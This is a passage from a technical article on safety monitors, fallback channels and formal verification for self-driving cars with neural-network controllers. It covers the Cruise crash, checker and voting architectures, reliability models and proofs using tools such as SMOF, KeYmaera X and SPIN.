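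The result doesn't separate the benefit of lane changes from that of braking. The added controller is a neural network trained on a typical version of the same cut-in scenario, and it uses the same cameras as the driving network. It lacks the independence and simplicity that make it possible to prove how a monitor will behave. The result does support acting early, while the car still has several ways to avoid a collision.

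### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A fallback manoeuvre that is usually correct, such as pulling over, can be disastrous in a particular case. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m (20 feet) at up to roughly 3 m/s. She survived with serious injuries.

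In a recall notice that November, Cruise explained that the collision detection system had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and commanded the car to move out of traffic. Pulling over is sensible after a light side impact on a busy road, since a car stopped in a live lane can cause another crash. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay stopped after a collision like this one. By then California had suspended the company's permits for driverless operation.

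Machin's rule that every intervention needs a precondition applies here. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way, and Cruise's software started the manoeuvre without establishing that. A car that stays put needlessly blocks a lane, which is far less serious than the death it could cause by moving without checking. If a car has tracked a pedestrian up to impact and can't locate her afterwards, it should therefore remain stationary until a person has looked underneath it.

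## Keeping the car driven after its controller is overruled

When a monitor rejects the learned controller's output, something else has to steer and brake the car until it stops or the controller can resume. The simplest monitors provide no replacement, so the system is fail-silent, meaning it gives no output after a detected failure. A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure, perhaps at reduced performance.

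### Why silence is enough only with a driver

In the running example, a car that receives no commands coasts for about two thirds of a kilometre before it stops, and it may leave its lane long before that. If the steering returns to centre on a bend with a radius of 300 m, a car at 20 m/s is 1.5 m off its path after 1.5 s.

Driver-assistance systems can accept this because a person is already in charge. If a lane-keeping system detects a fault and switches off with a warning sound, the driver takes over the steering. How well this works depends on how closely the driver is paying attention, as the Tempe crash showed.

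At Level 4 of driving automation, the car drives itself within set conditions and nobody has to supervise it. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* notes that the person inside could be texting, working or asleep. The company, which supplies safety technology for such cars, suggests a limit of about one failure in 100 million hours, or roughly 10,000 years of continuous driving. Steiner's *Safety Architectures for Self-Driving Cars* states that safe self-driving cars must be fail-operational.

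A car whose controller has been overruled doesn't have to finish its trip. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) requires only that the system continue to operate safely for a certain time after a component fails. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* gives the minimum as degraded functionality for a limited period. The time needed depends on where the car can stop. Braking at 3 m/s² from 20 m/s takes less than 7 s, but driving out of a tunnel to a safe stopping place could take minutes.

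### Commander and monitor

In *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević describe the basic two-part design, which they call commander/monitor and others call doer/checker. The commander processes the sensor data and plans a trajectory. The monitor uses its own, simpler processing to find the free space, the area where the car can move without hitting anything. If the whole trajectory lies inside the free space, a checking module forwards it to the steering and brakes. Otherwise the module forwards nothing, and a backup has to take over.

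The monitor can pass an unsafe trajectory or reject a safe one. If it passes an unsafe trajectory, the car follows it, because no other part of the design can block it. Mehmed and colleagues leave this error to diverse design and certification, and concentrate on rejections of safe trajectories. These happen easily because a simpler monitor tends to estimate obstacles' outlines less precisely. For example, the commander may plan to pass a parked van with half a metre to spare, while the monitor's coarser outline of the van covers that half metre. If the car brakes at every such rejection, a car behind may run into it.

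Their remedy is to send the monitor's free space to the commander, which then plans only within the area that both consider free. The commander leaves more room around the van, and the trajectory passes the check. The ride may be less comfortable, but the monitor stays independent because the information flows only from the monitor to the commander. A faulty monitor can't make the commander drive into an obstacle that the commander has detected, since combining the two areas this way can only shrink the commander's own free space.

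Mehmed and colleagues prove in an abstract model that this exchange eliminates false rejections. They use k-induction, which shows that a property holds for the first *k* steps and that *k* good steps in a row always lead to another. The proof assumes that at most one part fails at a time and that the overlap always contains a usable trajectory when both parts work correctly. In a narrow street with cars parked on both sides, even without a fault, the monitor's safety margins might close the gap. The car would then have to stop, and the proof doesn't rule that out on a real road.

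*The Safety Shell* (2023) examines a similar design and finds that it largely eliminates switches to the fallback caused by ghost objects (nonexistent obstacles that the monitor detects), because the controller plans around them. The paper also warns that developers may end up building the two views of the road together, which would make them less independent.

### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to a common version of the two-part design in which the safety layer leaves the driving software in command until that software appears to have failed. The layer typically relies on the software's self-tests and on a heartbeat, a signal the software sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. The designers argue that a failure will stop the heartbeat, which will cause the safety layer to take over.

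The argument depends on the driving software stopping its output when it fails. Koopman's counterexample is a heartbeat signal generated by a timer in the computer, which can continue after large parts of the software have crashed or begun to produce wrong results. A self-test has a similar weakness, because the fault may disable the test too. Even a test that works shows only that the software runs as designed, and the design may be unsafe.

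The objection applies especially to learned controllers. In the running example, the network commands +1 m/s² on time, ten times a second, and the computer would pass every self-test. A safety layer that takes over only when commands stop arriving would not act before the impact.

A related mistake is to let the driving software override the monitor, because a faulty controller could then cancel the check meant to catch it. Developers may be tempted to allow this when the monitor rejects too many harmless manoeuvres. Koopman proposes a thought experiment to find such weaknesses, in which the designer imagines that the driving software knows the full design and is trying to cause harm. If it could succeed, the software is safety-critical, and its developers must build it to a correspondingly high standard.

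A designer could meet that standard, but this would give up the main advantage of having a monitor, and nobody knows how to do it for a large network. A designer could also object that a driving network isn't malicious. Koopman accepts arguments that a harmful failure is unlikely, but only with strong evidence. That evidence may be hard to produce for a controller trained together with its monitor, because training can reward any unsafe command that the monitor misses.

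It is better to check every output of the controller and ignore what its software reports about its own health. The checker, which is simple enough to verify, then silences the controller when an output fails the check, so the controller may fail in any way. But the car still depends on the controller for any safety property the checker leaves out. If the checker is too strict, its developers have to improve it or share its free space with the controller, as Mehmed and colleagues do.

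### Adding a fallback channel

When a checker shuts down a faulty controller, the whole function stops producing output. *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a Carnegie Mellon patent (Koopman, Wagner and colleagues, 2021), therefore adds a second channel whose only task is to bring the car to a safe state. Each channel has its own planner and its own checker, called a safety gate.

A small component, the priority selector, chooses between the channels at each step:

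- If the main channel's output has passed its gate, the selector sends it to the car.
- If only the fallback's output has passed, the selector sends that.
- If neither has, the selector orders a motion stop, which cuts the throttle and applies the brakes.

In the patent, a gate checks both planners' plans, including the fallback's, so neither planner has to be reliable for the car to be safe. Unreliable planners would still make the car stop often. In the original Simplex design, nothing checks the safety controller, so its developers have to build it to the highest standard.

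The fallback's gate also stores the last plan that passed and checks it again at every step, so the car still has a plan if the fallback planner crashes. The fallback channel supplies limits on the main channel's acceleration, braking and changes of curvature, and the main gate rejects any output outside them. Once the fallback is driving, it has a limited time to stop the car. When that time runs out, the fallback's gate blocks its output and the selector commands the motion stop. The selector is the one part that must not fail unnoticed, so a loss of its output must trigger a stop.

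The fallback can take over sooner if it is already running. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems* distinguishes a safety path in hot standby, which runs all the time, from a fallback path in cold standby, which has to start first. If starting takes one second, the obstacle detected at 60 m in the running example is already too close.

The fallback must also be able to send commands to the brakes and steering. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) places the last safety layer on a separate controller with its own sensor data and a second network. The driving software can use only the first network, so if a fault floods that network with messages, the safety layer may still be able to manoeuvre the car.

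### Majority voting

A designer can also replace the checker with a vote among three complete driving systems. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for a car that drives itself on motorways. Three channels, each with different software, process the sensor data and plan a trajectory. Two identical voters compare the three trajectories. Since different programs rarely produce exactly the same trajectory, the voters select two that are similar enough and send one of them to the car.

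If one channel fails, the other two outvote it and the car continues normally. If two channels make the same mistake, the voters choose the unsafe trajectory over the safe one. This could well happen when the channels are three networks trained on similar data. If two channels stop producing output, the voters follow the third, even though they have nothing to compare it with.

Voting can also fail when every channel proposes a safe response to an obstacle. One channel may steer left, another may steer right, and the third may brake. Because no two agree, the voters fall back on a stopping manoeuvre stored in advance.

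Designers can also use voting for individual parts of the driving task. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) uses voting only for perception, within a path built on AI models. It adds a separate perception path without AI in case the models fail together.

### Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback

Mobileye developed a compromise between checking and voting. In the simplest case, camera, radar and lidar each indicate whether the car should brake for a vehicle ahead. According to Driving Vision News, in *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, the company argues against braking whenever any one of the three indicates it should, because this triples the probability of unnecessary braking. A majority vote avoids this, but it is defined only for yes-or-no questions, and three systems that estimate the course of the lane may give three different answers.

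In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz therefore give the three systems different roles. The Primary and the Fallback each predict where the lane is, and the Guardian only judges whether the Primary's prediction is valid. The car uses the Primary's prediction if the Guardian accepts it and the Fallback's otherwise. Mobileye describes the same arrangement for whole trajectories, with two complete self-driving systems as Primary and Fallback.

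For a yes-or-no question, the result is the same as a majority vote. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows them. If they disagree, it follows the lidar, which must agree with one of the two.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also state that if each system fails with a probability of at most *ε*, and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability of order *ε*². A single error is harmless. If only the Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects its prediction and the car uses the Fallback's correct one. If only the Guardian is wrong, it rejects a good prediction, and the Fallback supplies another good one. An error by the Fallback has no effect while the car is using the Primary. The combination fails only if at least two of the three fail together, which has a probability of 3*ε*² − 2*ε*³ if each fails with probability *ε*. If each fails once in a thousand decisions,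 the combination fails about three times in a million. Heavy rain that affects all three sensors would raise the real figure.

The Guardian's false alarms disrupt the trip less than those of an ordinary checker, because the Fallback can keep driving instead of stopping the car. However, this design requires a second complete driving system. Mobileye's rule also doesn't check the Fallback at the moment it takes over.

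| Design | Who checks | Who drives next | If the checker passes an unsafe plan | If the checker rejects a safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander and monitor | Monitor | Nobody, unless there is a backup | The car follows the plan | The car loses its driver |
| Doer/checker with fallback | A checker for each channel, or one for both | Fallback, which stops the car | The car follows the plan | The car makes a needless stop |
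| Majority vote | The other channels | The agreeing channels | Two channels share the error, and the car follows it | No two channels agree, and the car makes its stored stop |
| Primary-Guardian-Fallback | Guardian, for the Primary only | Fallback, which can continue the trip | The car follows the Primary | The car follows the Fallback |

### The Florence and TTTech comparison

Drago and colleagues, from the University of Florence and TTTech Auto, compared four such designs in one mathematical model. Two are variants of doer/checker with a fallback. The layer-wise design, which comes from the Carnegie Mellon work, gives each channel its own checker, while the channel-wise design uses one checker for both. The third, AD-EYE, sets limits for the main channel but does not check the fallback's plans. The fourth is the majority vote.

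The model is a stochastic activity network, a diagram of states in which components fail at random. The car begins in a working state and ends in either a safe state (a controlled stop) or an unsafe one. Failure rates are constant, and failed components are not repaired. The team took the model's parameters from preliminary estimates and from guidelines agreed with an industry working group.

| Assumption | Baseline value |
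|---|---|
| Failures of a complex component, such as a planner or checker | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| Failures of a simple component, such as a voter or selector | 1 in 1,000,000 hours |
| Share of complex failures that affect only one component | 87.5% |
| Share of failed complex components that give wrong output instead of none | 30% |
| Success of the stored emergency stop | 85% |
| Disagreement between healthy voting channels | 1 in 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 hours |

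The team evaluated each design at intervals up to 35,000 hours and as time approached infinity. It published the results as curves and rankings.

| Design | Avoiding an unsafe state up to 35,000 hours | Mean time until the car stops or becomes unsafe | Ending safely in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | Best | Medium | Low |
| Channel-wise | Second by the end | Short | Second best |
| AD-EYE | Fourth | Short | Best |
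| Vote, rare disagreement | Third by the end | Among the longest | Low |
| Vote, medium disagreement | Fifth | Among the longest | Low |
| Vote, frequent disagreement | Worst | Shortest | Medium |

The main trade-off is between stopping early and driving on. The channel-wise design stops the car when any of its three complex components fails, which first happens after roughly 35,000 hours on average. The layer-wise design can continue with a failed fallback, and a voting car can continue with a failed channel. Both stay in service longer but are then exposed to the next failure. This is why the layer-wise design does best over the modelled period and poorly in the long run. In a robotaxi fleet that inspects its cars every night, failures would have less time to accumulate, so the long-run column probably matters less than the first.

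A longer time to failure can result from faults going undetected. In AD-EYE, that time increased when the team assumed that more failures produce wrong output instead of silence. A silent component tends to trigger an immediate stop, but a fallback that has begun to produce bad plans can go unnoticed, which leaves the car in service with a backup that doesn't work.

The results also depend heavily on the stored emergency stop, especially for AD-EYE and the channel-wise design. In the channel-wise design, the car makes this stop whenever the checker no longer produces output. At the baseline values, that happens about six times in a million hours, and 15% of the stops fail. These failed stops alone therefore lead to an unsafe state about once in 1.1 million hours, about 90 times TTTech Auto's limit for all failures combined. Even if nothing else failed, meeting that limit would require the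 stored stop to fail no more than about once in 600 attempts.

Drago and colleagues call their findings indicative because they have not compared them with real systems. Their model also assumes that a component stays failed once it fails, which is less true of learned controllers. A network may misread one scene and drive well a minute later. Such lapses can be far more frequent than once in 100,000 hours. In the San Francisco test by Vitelli and colleagues, the fallback was in control for almost 8% of the driving time. A car that ended its trip at the first such lapse would rarely reach its destination, so a practical design has to let the learned controller resume driving.

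### Handing control back

Koopman and colleagues' selector uses the main channel whenever that channel's output passes its gate, so control returns to it by default. Similarly, the checks that Vitelli's team built return control to the network as soon as one of its trajectories passes. This keeps interruptions short, but if the controller's output keeps alternating between safe and unsafe, control of the car keeps switching between the controller and the fallback. If the two steer around an obstacle on opposite sides, rapid switching is as dangerous as blending their commands.

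Separate thresholds for starting and ending an intervention prevent much of this, but distance is a poor guide to whether the controller is fit to resume. In the running example, a monitor that brakes at 60 m stops the car almost 20 m short of the obstacle. At a standstill the minimum safe distance is close to zero, so a rule based only on distance would let the controller resume, even though it still hasn't detected the obstacle. The controller then accelerates at 1 m/s². After 5.5 s the car is moving at 5.5 m/s, and the monitor has to brake fully again.

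The designer could keep the controller running while the fallback drives, and require its proposed trajectories to pass the check for two seconds in a row before the controller regains control. This may not be enough if the trajectories are short. A 3 s trajectory that moves the car 4.5 m and reaches 3 m/s leaves plenty of room to stop, so every proposal passes even though the controller isn't accounting for the obstacle. A 6 s trajectory would fail, because the car would have covered 18 m and could no longer stop in time.

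The designer therefore needs evidence that the controller now accounts for the hazard that caused the intervention. The check can cover a longer period, or the monitor can send its estimate of the free space to the controller, as Mehmed and colleagues propose. The controller's report that it has recovered isn't enough, for the reasons Koopman gives.

When the controller takes over again, it has to plan from the car's measured position and speed. If it resumes its old plan, which was made for a car travelling at 20 m/s, it may accelerate hard to catch up. The fallback must also have a new stopping plan ready before it hands back control, since the controller may fail again immediately.

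The surest way to prevent repeated switching is never to return control to the main channel. In the four designs that Drago and colleagues modelled, control passes from the main channel to a stopping manoeuvre, which ends the trip. This is the right rule when a computer has broken, but if the monitor misclassifies a plastic bag as an obstacle, the same rule would leave a driverless car standing in traffic until somebody could attend to it.

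A designer can combine the two approaches by choosing between them according to why the monitor intervened. After a hardware fault, the fallback stops the car and keeps control. After a rejected trajectory, the controller may resume once the conditions hold and a minimum time has passed, but only a limited number of times. For example, a third intervention within ten minutes could end the trip at the next safe stopping place. The limit must apply only to returning control to the controller, because a monitor that stopped intervening after reaching the limit would be worse than one that switched too often.

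### What the companies have disclosed

Several companies describe a learned driver with a separate channel beside it, but their descriptions differ in what they establish.

| Company | What it has described | What the description leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | An end-to-end driver and a parallel classical safety stack in the Mercedes-Benz CLA | How often the classical stack takes over, and how well it drives |
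| Waymo | A separate onboard layer that validates the network's trajectories | Whether the layer can detect an obstacle that the main model misses |
| Mobileye | The roles and selection rule of Primary-Guardian-Fallback | Whether the three systems fail independently in traffic |
| Wayve | A driver built on an end-to-end network | Whether a separate channel checks the network |

NVIDIA's account comes closest to describing a learned driver paired with a rule-based one. Wayve's approach is usually called "end-to-end", but that term describes how developers train the driver, not whether anything checks the driver's output.

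Mobileye has published the most about its selection rule, mainly in 2024. In its example the three systems differ by sensor, and the rule doesn't require any of them to be rule-based. The rule-based part of Mobileye's design is RSS. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also mention an end-to-end network that outputs driving commands directly, but they regard it as a redundant backup that may fail fairly often.

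Mobileye's *True Redundancy* claims that the car has two independent perception systems, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar, and can continue safely if one fails. That would make perception fail-operational, but the claim is the company's own and comes without test results. *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, January 2026) reports that the company was developing another layer for slower reasoning about the driving situation. Mobileye keeps that layer separate from the fast decisions on which safety depends, so it isn't a substitute for the Guardian.

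## Proving that the monitor keeps the car safe

A fallback that performs well in tests can still fail in an untested situation. For stronger assurance, a designer has to prove that the monitor keeps its invariant in every situation within stated limits. The proof can be short for a monitor that only blocks a command, but is usually much longer for one that brakes or steers.

### What the designer has to prove

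A proof for an inhibition must show that the monitor catches every unsafe command and that everything the car can still do after the block is safe. A proof for an active intervention must also show that the manoeuvre reaches safety from every state in which the monitor can start it, that the car is physically able to carry it out from each of those states, and that interventions for different hazards don't conflict. The table applies these obligations to a car waiting at a junction and to the running example.

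| What must hold | Holding a car at a junction | Braking for an obstacle at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches the danger in time | It rejects every command to pull out while traffic is crossing | It brakes at least 40.4 m from the obstacle |
| Whatever can still happen is safe | The stationary car stays out of the crossing traffic | The car stays short of the obstacle while braking and afterwards |
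| The manoeuvre works from every starting state | No manoeuvre is needed | The car can stop from every speed and gap at which the monitor may start braking |
| The manoeuvre is physically available | The brakes hold the car | The brakes respond within 0.3 s and deliver 6 m/s², even if the controller has failed |
| Interventions do not conflict | No other rule orders the car to move | No other rule forbids hard braking, for example because of a truck close behind |

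Starting states are easy to overlook. At 20 m/s, the monitor can't prevent a crash with an obstacle that first appears 30 m ahead, so the designer has to prove that the car never drives that fast where an obstacle could first appear that close. With 30 m of visibility, the same braking figures limit the car to about 17 m/s.

Masson's team rejected a manoeuvre because it could not be sure that the robot would be able to perform it. The robot checks runway lights, and the original plan was for it to drive itself off the runway if an aircraft had to make an emergency landing. To rely on this, the team would have had to certify the navigation, battery, sensors and motors together, and the robot could not measure its battery charge precisely. The team instead had the robot report its position regularly and stop as soon as it lost contact, so that the operator could fetch it.

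A monitor that keeps the car parked forever would meet every obligation in the table, so the designer must also prove that the monitor is permissive enough for the car to do its job.

### Searching for rules with a model checker

The Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF), developed at LAAS, finds a monitor's rules and proves them in the same process. Masson explains it with the runway robot's simplest invariant, *v* < *v*max. The designer divides each variable into bands. Speed has three bands, as it did for the robot with an arm. Band 0 lies below the safety margin, band 1 is the margin, and band 2, which begins at *v*max, is catastrophic here. The designer models one invariant at a time, which keeps each model small enough for a person to check.

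The designer next describes each available intervention by its effect and its preconditions. Masson gives braking the effect next(*v*) ≠ *v* + 1, which means only that the speed band does not rise. Masson also adds the precondition that the speed was in band 0 one step earlier. Without it, the monitor could delay braking until the robot was just below *v*max, when the real brakes could no longer act in time. The designer calculates the margin's width separately, from the worst case for the robot's motion and the monitor's reaction time.

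The requirements are formulas in computation tree logic, where A means "on every path", E means "on at least one path", G means "at every step" and F means "at some step". In these formulas, *s* stands for each non-catastrophic state in turn.

| Requirement | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | AG ¬*cata* | No path reaches a catastrophic state |
| Simple permissiveness | EF *s* | The robot can reach *s* from its starting state |
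| Universal permissiveness | AG EF *s* | The robot can reach *s* from any state it can get into |

A program then searches for rules by assigning interventions to the warning states. It tests the assignments with the model checker NuSMV, which examines all the behaviour the model allows. The speed limit has one warning state and one solution, braking in band 1. With two interventions, each warning state has four options (neither, either one or both), so a larger model with 16 warning states has about 4 billion possible assignments. The program therefore builds assignments step by step and drops unpromising ones early.

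Once every invariant has its rules, the designer merges the models and checks them for conflicts. For each pair of incompatible interventions *i* and *j*, the model checker must confirm AG ¬(*i* ∧ *j*), meaning that the monitor never applies both at once. The designer has to list any incompatible pairs that aren't evident from the model. The designer also rechecks permissiveness, since two sets of rules that each leave the robot enough freedom may not do so together. The rules for the runway robot's four invariants passed.

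### When no acceptable rules exist

The search can end without a result even when safe rules exist. The runway robot must not enter forbidden zones, and its monitor can only bring it to a full stop. If the monitor stops the robot near a zone, the robot can't drive away again, so it can't return to states farther from the zone. This violates universal permissiveness, so SMOF returns no rules. When Masson removed the permissiveness requirement and ran the search again, it found the expected rule, which showed that this requirement had caused the failure.

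Masson describes four ways out, each with a cost.

| What the designer changes | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitor can observe | An extra lidar lets the monitor distinguish low runway lights from people | Another sensor must be reliable |
| What the monitor can do | The monitor of a factory robot can lock the gripper, so the robot can't pick up a box with its arm already tilted | Another function must be reliable |
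| The safety requirement | The robot may tilt a box inside the storage area, where parts would fall only a short way | People accept a remaining hazard |
| The permissiveness requirement | The monitor may stop the robot in a place from which it can't restart by itself | Somebody has to fetch the robot |

A robotaxi company that makes the last change accepts that a car may stand in traffic until someone reaches it. After switching to simple permissiveness, the designer also can't tell from the result whether an intervention makes one state unreachable or nearly all of them. Masson's thesis adds tools that identify the unreachable states, let the designer specify which functions must remain available, and suggest new interventions.

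Some models are too large for SMOF's search for safety rules. To measure the runway lights, the robot has to drive so close to them that it is always in a warning state. A full stop would be safe but would prevent the measurement, so the team added an inhibition that keeps the robot from turning towards the lights. SMOF found rules for a simplified model with a single obstacle, which had 16 warning states. A realistic model with several obstacles had 94, and two interventions can be assigned to those states in more than 10⁵⁶ ways. The thorough search did not finish in a realistic time, and a faster one finished in four minutes without finding any rules.

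The team then wrote the rules by hand, based on the simplified model, and used NuSMV to confirm that they were safe and universally permissive. So a designer can often prove rules that the program can't find. In some states, the rules apply the full stop and the turning limit together, because a light can be closer than the robot's braking distance.

### A proof that includes the car's motion

SMOF proves that the rules are right if every intervention has its stated effect, but it doesn't prove, for example, that a car at 20 m/s can stop in 40.4 m. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) includes the car's motion in the proof. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. It is designed for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion.

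The model has two cars on a straight single lane, a monitored car with a neural controller and one other car. In each round of the model's loop, the other car chooses any acceleration within its limits. The monitored car's controller then chooses one too, or does nothing if its last decision was less than *T* seconds ago. If the controller's choice fails a safety check, a fallback overrides it. When the monitored car is behind, the fallback brakes at the assured rate or harder. Both cars then move according to the equations of motion.

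The check asks whether the car could follow the chosen acceleration *a* until the next decision, then brake at the assured rate and still not hit the other car. In the notation used earlier for the RSS distance, if the car will still be moving at the next decision, the gap *d* must satisfy

*d* > *v*₁²/(2*b*₁) + (*a*/*b*₁ + 1)(½*aT*² + *v*₁*T*) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂).

With the values of the running example and *T* = 0.3 s, the right side is 40.4 m for a stationary obstacle. The expression is the RSS distance with its terms rearranged, except that *a* is the acceleration the controller proposes rather than the highest possible. A command to hold the speed would therefore pass until the gap shrank to 39.3 m. The model also assumes that the other car may brake at least as hard as the monitored car's assured rate, which avoids the case where the RSS formula fails.

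The proof covers a trip of any length because it works by induction. It starts from a state in which assured braking would still prevent a crash and shows that each round of the loop leads to another such state. The proof uses symbols instead of numbers, so it holds for any values of braking, speed and reaction time that satisfy the model's conditions. Reaction time and braking may also vary during the drive, within their bounds.

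If the other car is approaching the monitored car from behind, the fallback accelerates. Prebet and colleagues prove this case separately. Their model contains only one other car, so it doesn't cover a car with an obstacle ahead and a fast vehicle behind, where the fallback would have to brake for one and accelerate for the other. It still has to be proved that interventions don't conflict in that situation.

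### Checking the network against the proof

The proof covers a model of the controller, which still has to be connected to the actual neural network. To connect them, a technique called ModelPlex derives an arithmetic formula from the proved model. The formula compares values from before and after a decision, and if they satisfy it, the proof allows that decision.

Prebet and colleagues use the formula in three ways. A monitor can evaluate it while the car drives and replace any command that fails. A shield can check the network's actions from most to least probable and execute the first that passes. Before deployment, a verification program can search the proved safe set for any input for which the network chooses an action that fails the formula. If no such input exists, the network needs no monitor for this hazard.

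The team trained two networks in highway-env, a driving simulator, and both failed verification. The first was trained mostly on traffic in which the car ahead seldom braked hard. For the second, the team used a smaller network and made emergency braking more common during training.

| Result | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 test drives with the car ahead braking hard | 996 | 0 |
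| Regions of inputs with unsafe actions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes reproduced from those regions in ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes reproduced with the car ahead braking hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Time for the verification | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |

The columns don't show which network is safer, because the team assumed different braking for the two and verified the second with up to five cars instead of two. The network in the second column completed 1,000 test drives without a crash, but the verification program then found thousands of situations in which it crashed, so passing the tests did not establish that it was safe. A few of these crashes occurred because the simulator calculates motion in coarse steps. In 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 with the car ahead braking, the car crashed even when it braked fully.

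With either the monitor or the shield, the first network had no crashes in 1,000 drives behind a hard-braking car. Its average reward, the simulator's score for good driving, rose from 5.4 to 16.5. At least in this simulation, a proved check can make an unsafe network drive safely. However, the monitor ran as an ordinary Python program, without the verified translation into machine code that the full method provides.

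### Proving that the car switches to a safe stop

For some monitors, the proof is mainly about which planner controls the vehicle, and less about how the vehicle moves. *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor* (Krook, Svensson and colleagues, 2019) studies an experimental electric vehicle at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology that drives itself from one car park to another. A program called the supervisor selects the planner. If GPS fails or a planner finds no path, the supervisor activates a safe-stop planner, which chooses from a library of stopping trajectories calculated in advance, giving priority to those that end outside the traffic lanes. If that planner finds none, the supervisor applies the emergency brakes.

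The team wrote seven requirements in linear temporal logic, where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". One of them, for example, is

□(SensorFailure → ◇(SafeStop ∨ EmergencyStop)).

In words, whenever a sensor fails, the vehicle eventually makes a safe stop or an emergency stop. SPIN, another model checker, proved all seven requirements in 247 s. The team also had SPIN check a statement that should be false, that the vehicle never reaches its destination, and SPIN disproved it in 0.6 s. This ruled out the possibility that the seven requirements held only because a mistake in the model kept the vehicle from completing any trip.

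Krook and colleagues prove that the supervisor starts the right manoeuvre, but they assume that a working safe-stop planner can stop the vehicle and that the emergency brakes always can. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so a stop ten minutes after the failure would satisfy the formula. For the obstacle 60 m ahead, the designer would need a separate proof about timing.

A model checker also can't check whether a formula expresses what its author meant. One requirement is that the car may make a safe stop only after a failure has occurred and the safe-stop planner has succeeded. But if "and" binds more tightly than "or", as is usual, the published formula requires the planner's success for only the last of the four listed failures. A safe stop after a GPS failure would then satisfy the formula even if the planner had failed. The brackets may be correct in the team's code, but if they aren't,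 a successful proof wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Krook's team translated the supervisor into SPIN's language by hand, which could also have introduced errors. To look for differences, the team ran the same scenario in simulation and on the real vehicle. In both, the vehicle stopped beside the road after a simulated GPS failure.

### Correcting commands between measurements

The methods above mostly decide at each measurement whether a command may pass. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) also lets the monitor act between measurements. The monitor can suppress a command, delay it or insert a new one. The designer writes the safety requirement as a hybrid automaton, a diagram of driving modes with equations for the motion within each mode and conditions for switching between modes.

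The example is an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car a set distance behind the vehicle ahead. The car must stay more than 10 m behind a vehicle travelling at a constant 13.9 m/s (50 km/h). It starts 95 m behind at 10 m/s, and its faulty controller sends one command a second.

| Time | Controller's command | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | Accelerate | Delays the command until 1.29 s, when the gap reaches 100 m |
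| 5.22 s | None | Inserts a command to hold the speed as the gap falls below 100 m |
| 9.0 s | Accelerate | Suppresses the command at a gap of about 79 m |
| 10.67 s | None | Inserts a command to slow down |

The monitor inhibits the controller when it delays or suppresses a command, and it intervenes actively when it inserts a command to slow down. Without the insertions, it would have had to wait until the next second to respond. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap could shrink by up to 10 m during that wait. The monitor took 4.67 ms on average to process a command.

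The team also requires the monitor to be transparent, which means it must leave safe commands unchanged and insert nothing unnecessary. This is narrower than SMOF's permissiveness, because a transparent monitor could still make some useful states unreachable, as long as every correction was necessary for safety.

Sarwar and colleagues call a property enforceable if every permitted state offers an action that leads to another permitted state. Taken literally, this condition is too weak, because one of their actions changes nothing and is always available. The designer needs an action that keeps the car safe as time passes. For example, a car 11 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s still satisfies the 10 m rule. But if it brakes at 6 m/s², the gap will shrink by more than 8 m before the two speeds match. The permitted set must exclude such states. In the case study, the team excludes them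 by calculating the highest safe speed for each gap.

### What the proofs assume

Each proof holds only while its premises are true. The table shows what happens at 20 m/s if one premise fails and the monitor still brakes at the distance calculated earlier. It compares this with a monitor that holds a waiting car at a level junction.

| Premise | How it fails | Monitor that brakes | Monitor that holds the car |
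|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate sensing | The measured gap is 2 m too long | The car hits the obstacle at 4.9 m/s | The car is safe unless the error hides crossing traffic |
| Timely effect | The brakes take 0.5 s instead of 0.3 s | The car hits the obstacle at 7.6 m/s | The car stays put |
| Assured braking | A wet road allows only 4 m/s² | The car hits the obstacle at 11.7 m/s | The car stays put |
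| Bounded behaviour of others | A car ahead at 15 m/s stops dead 26.3 m away | The car hits it at about 13 m/s | Another driver may still hit the waiting car |

Both kinds of monitor need accurate sensing. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* argues that estimates from deep-learning models "cannot be trusted to make safety-critical decisions". If so, the proof can't rely on the driving network's list of obstacles. When the sensors are uncertain, a monitor can keep a car waiting at a junction, but a moving car has no such default because braking and driving on can both cause a crash.

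Timing and braking matter more when the monitor takes control than when it only blocks a command. A blocked command to pull out has no effect, while a command to brake works only after the brakes respond. In the KeYmaera X model, commands take effect immediately, so a designer has to apply its check to the state the car will be in when the brakes respond. The "brake" command must also slow the car. In the simulator settings supplied with the case study that Prebet's team used, it lowered a target speed by one step. If a car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, the command set the target to 15 m/s, and the car accelerated. The team changed the setting before training its own networks. Krook's team leaves open how a vehicle could guarantee a safe stop after its brakes or steering fail.

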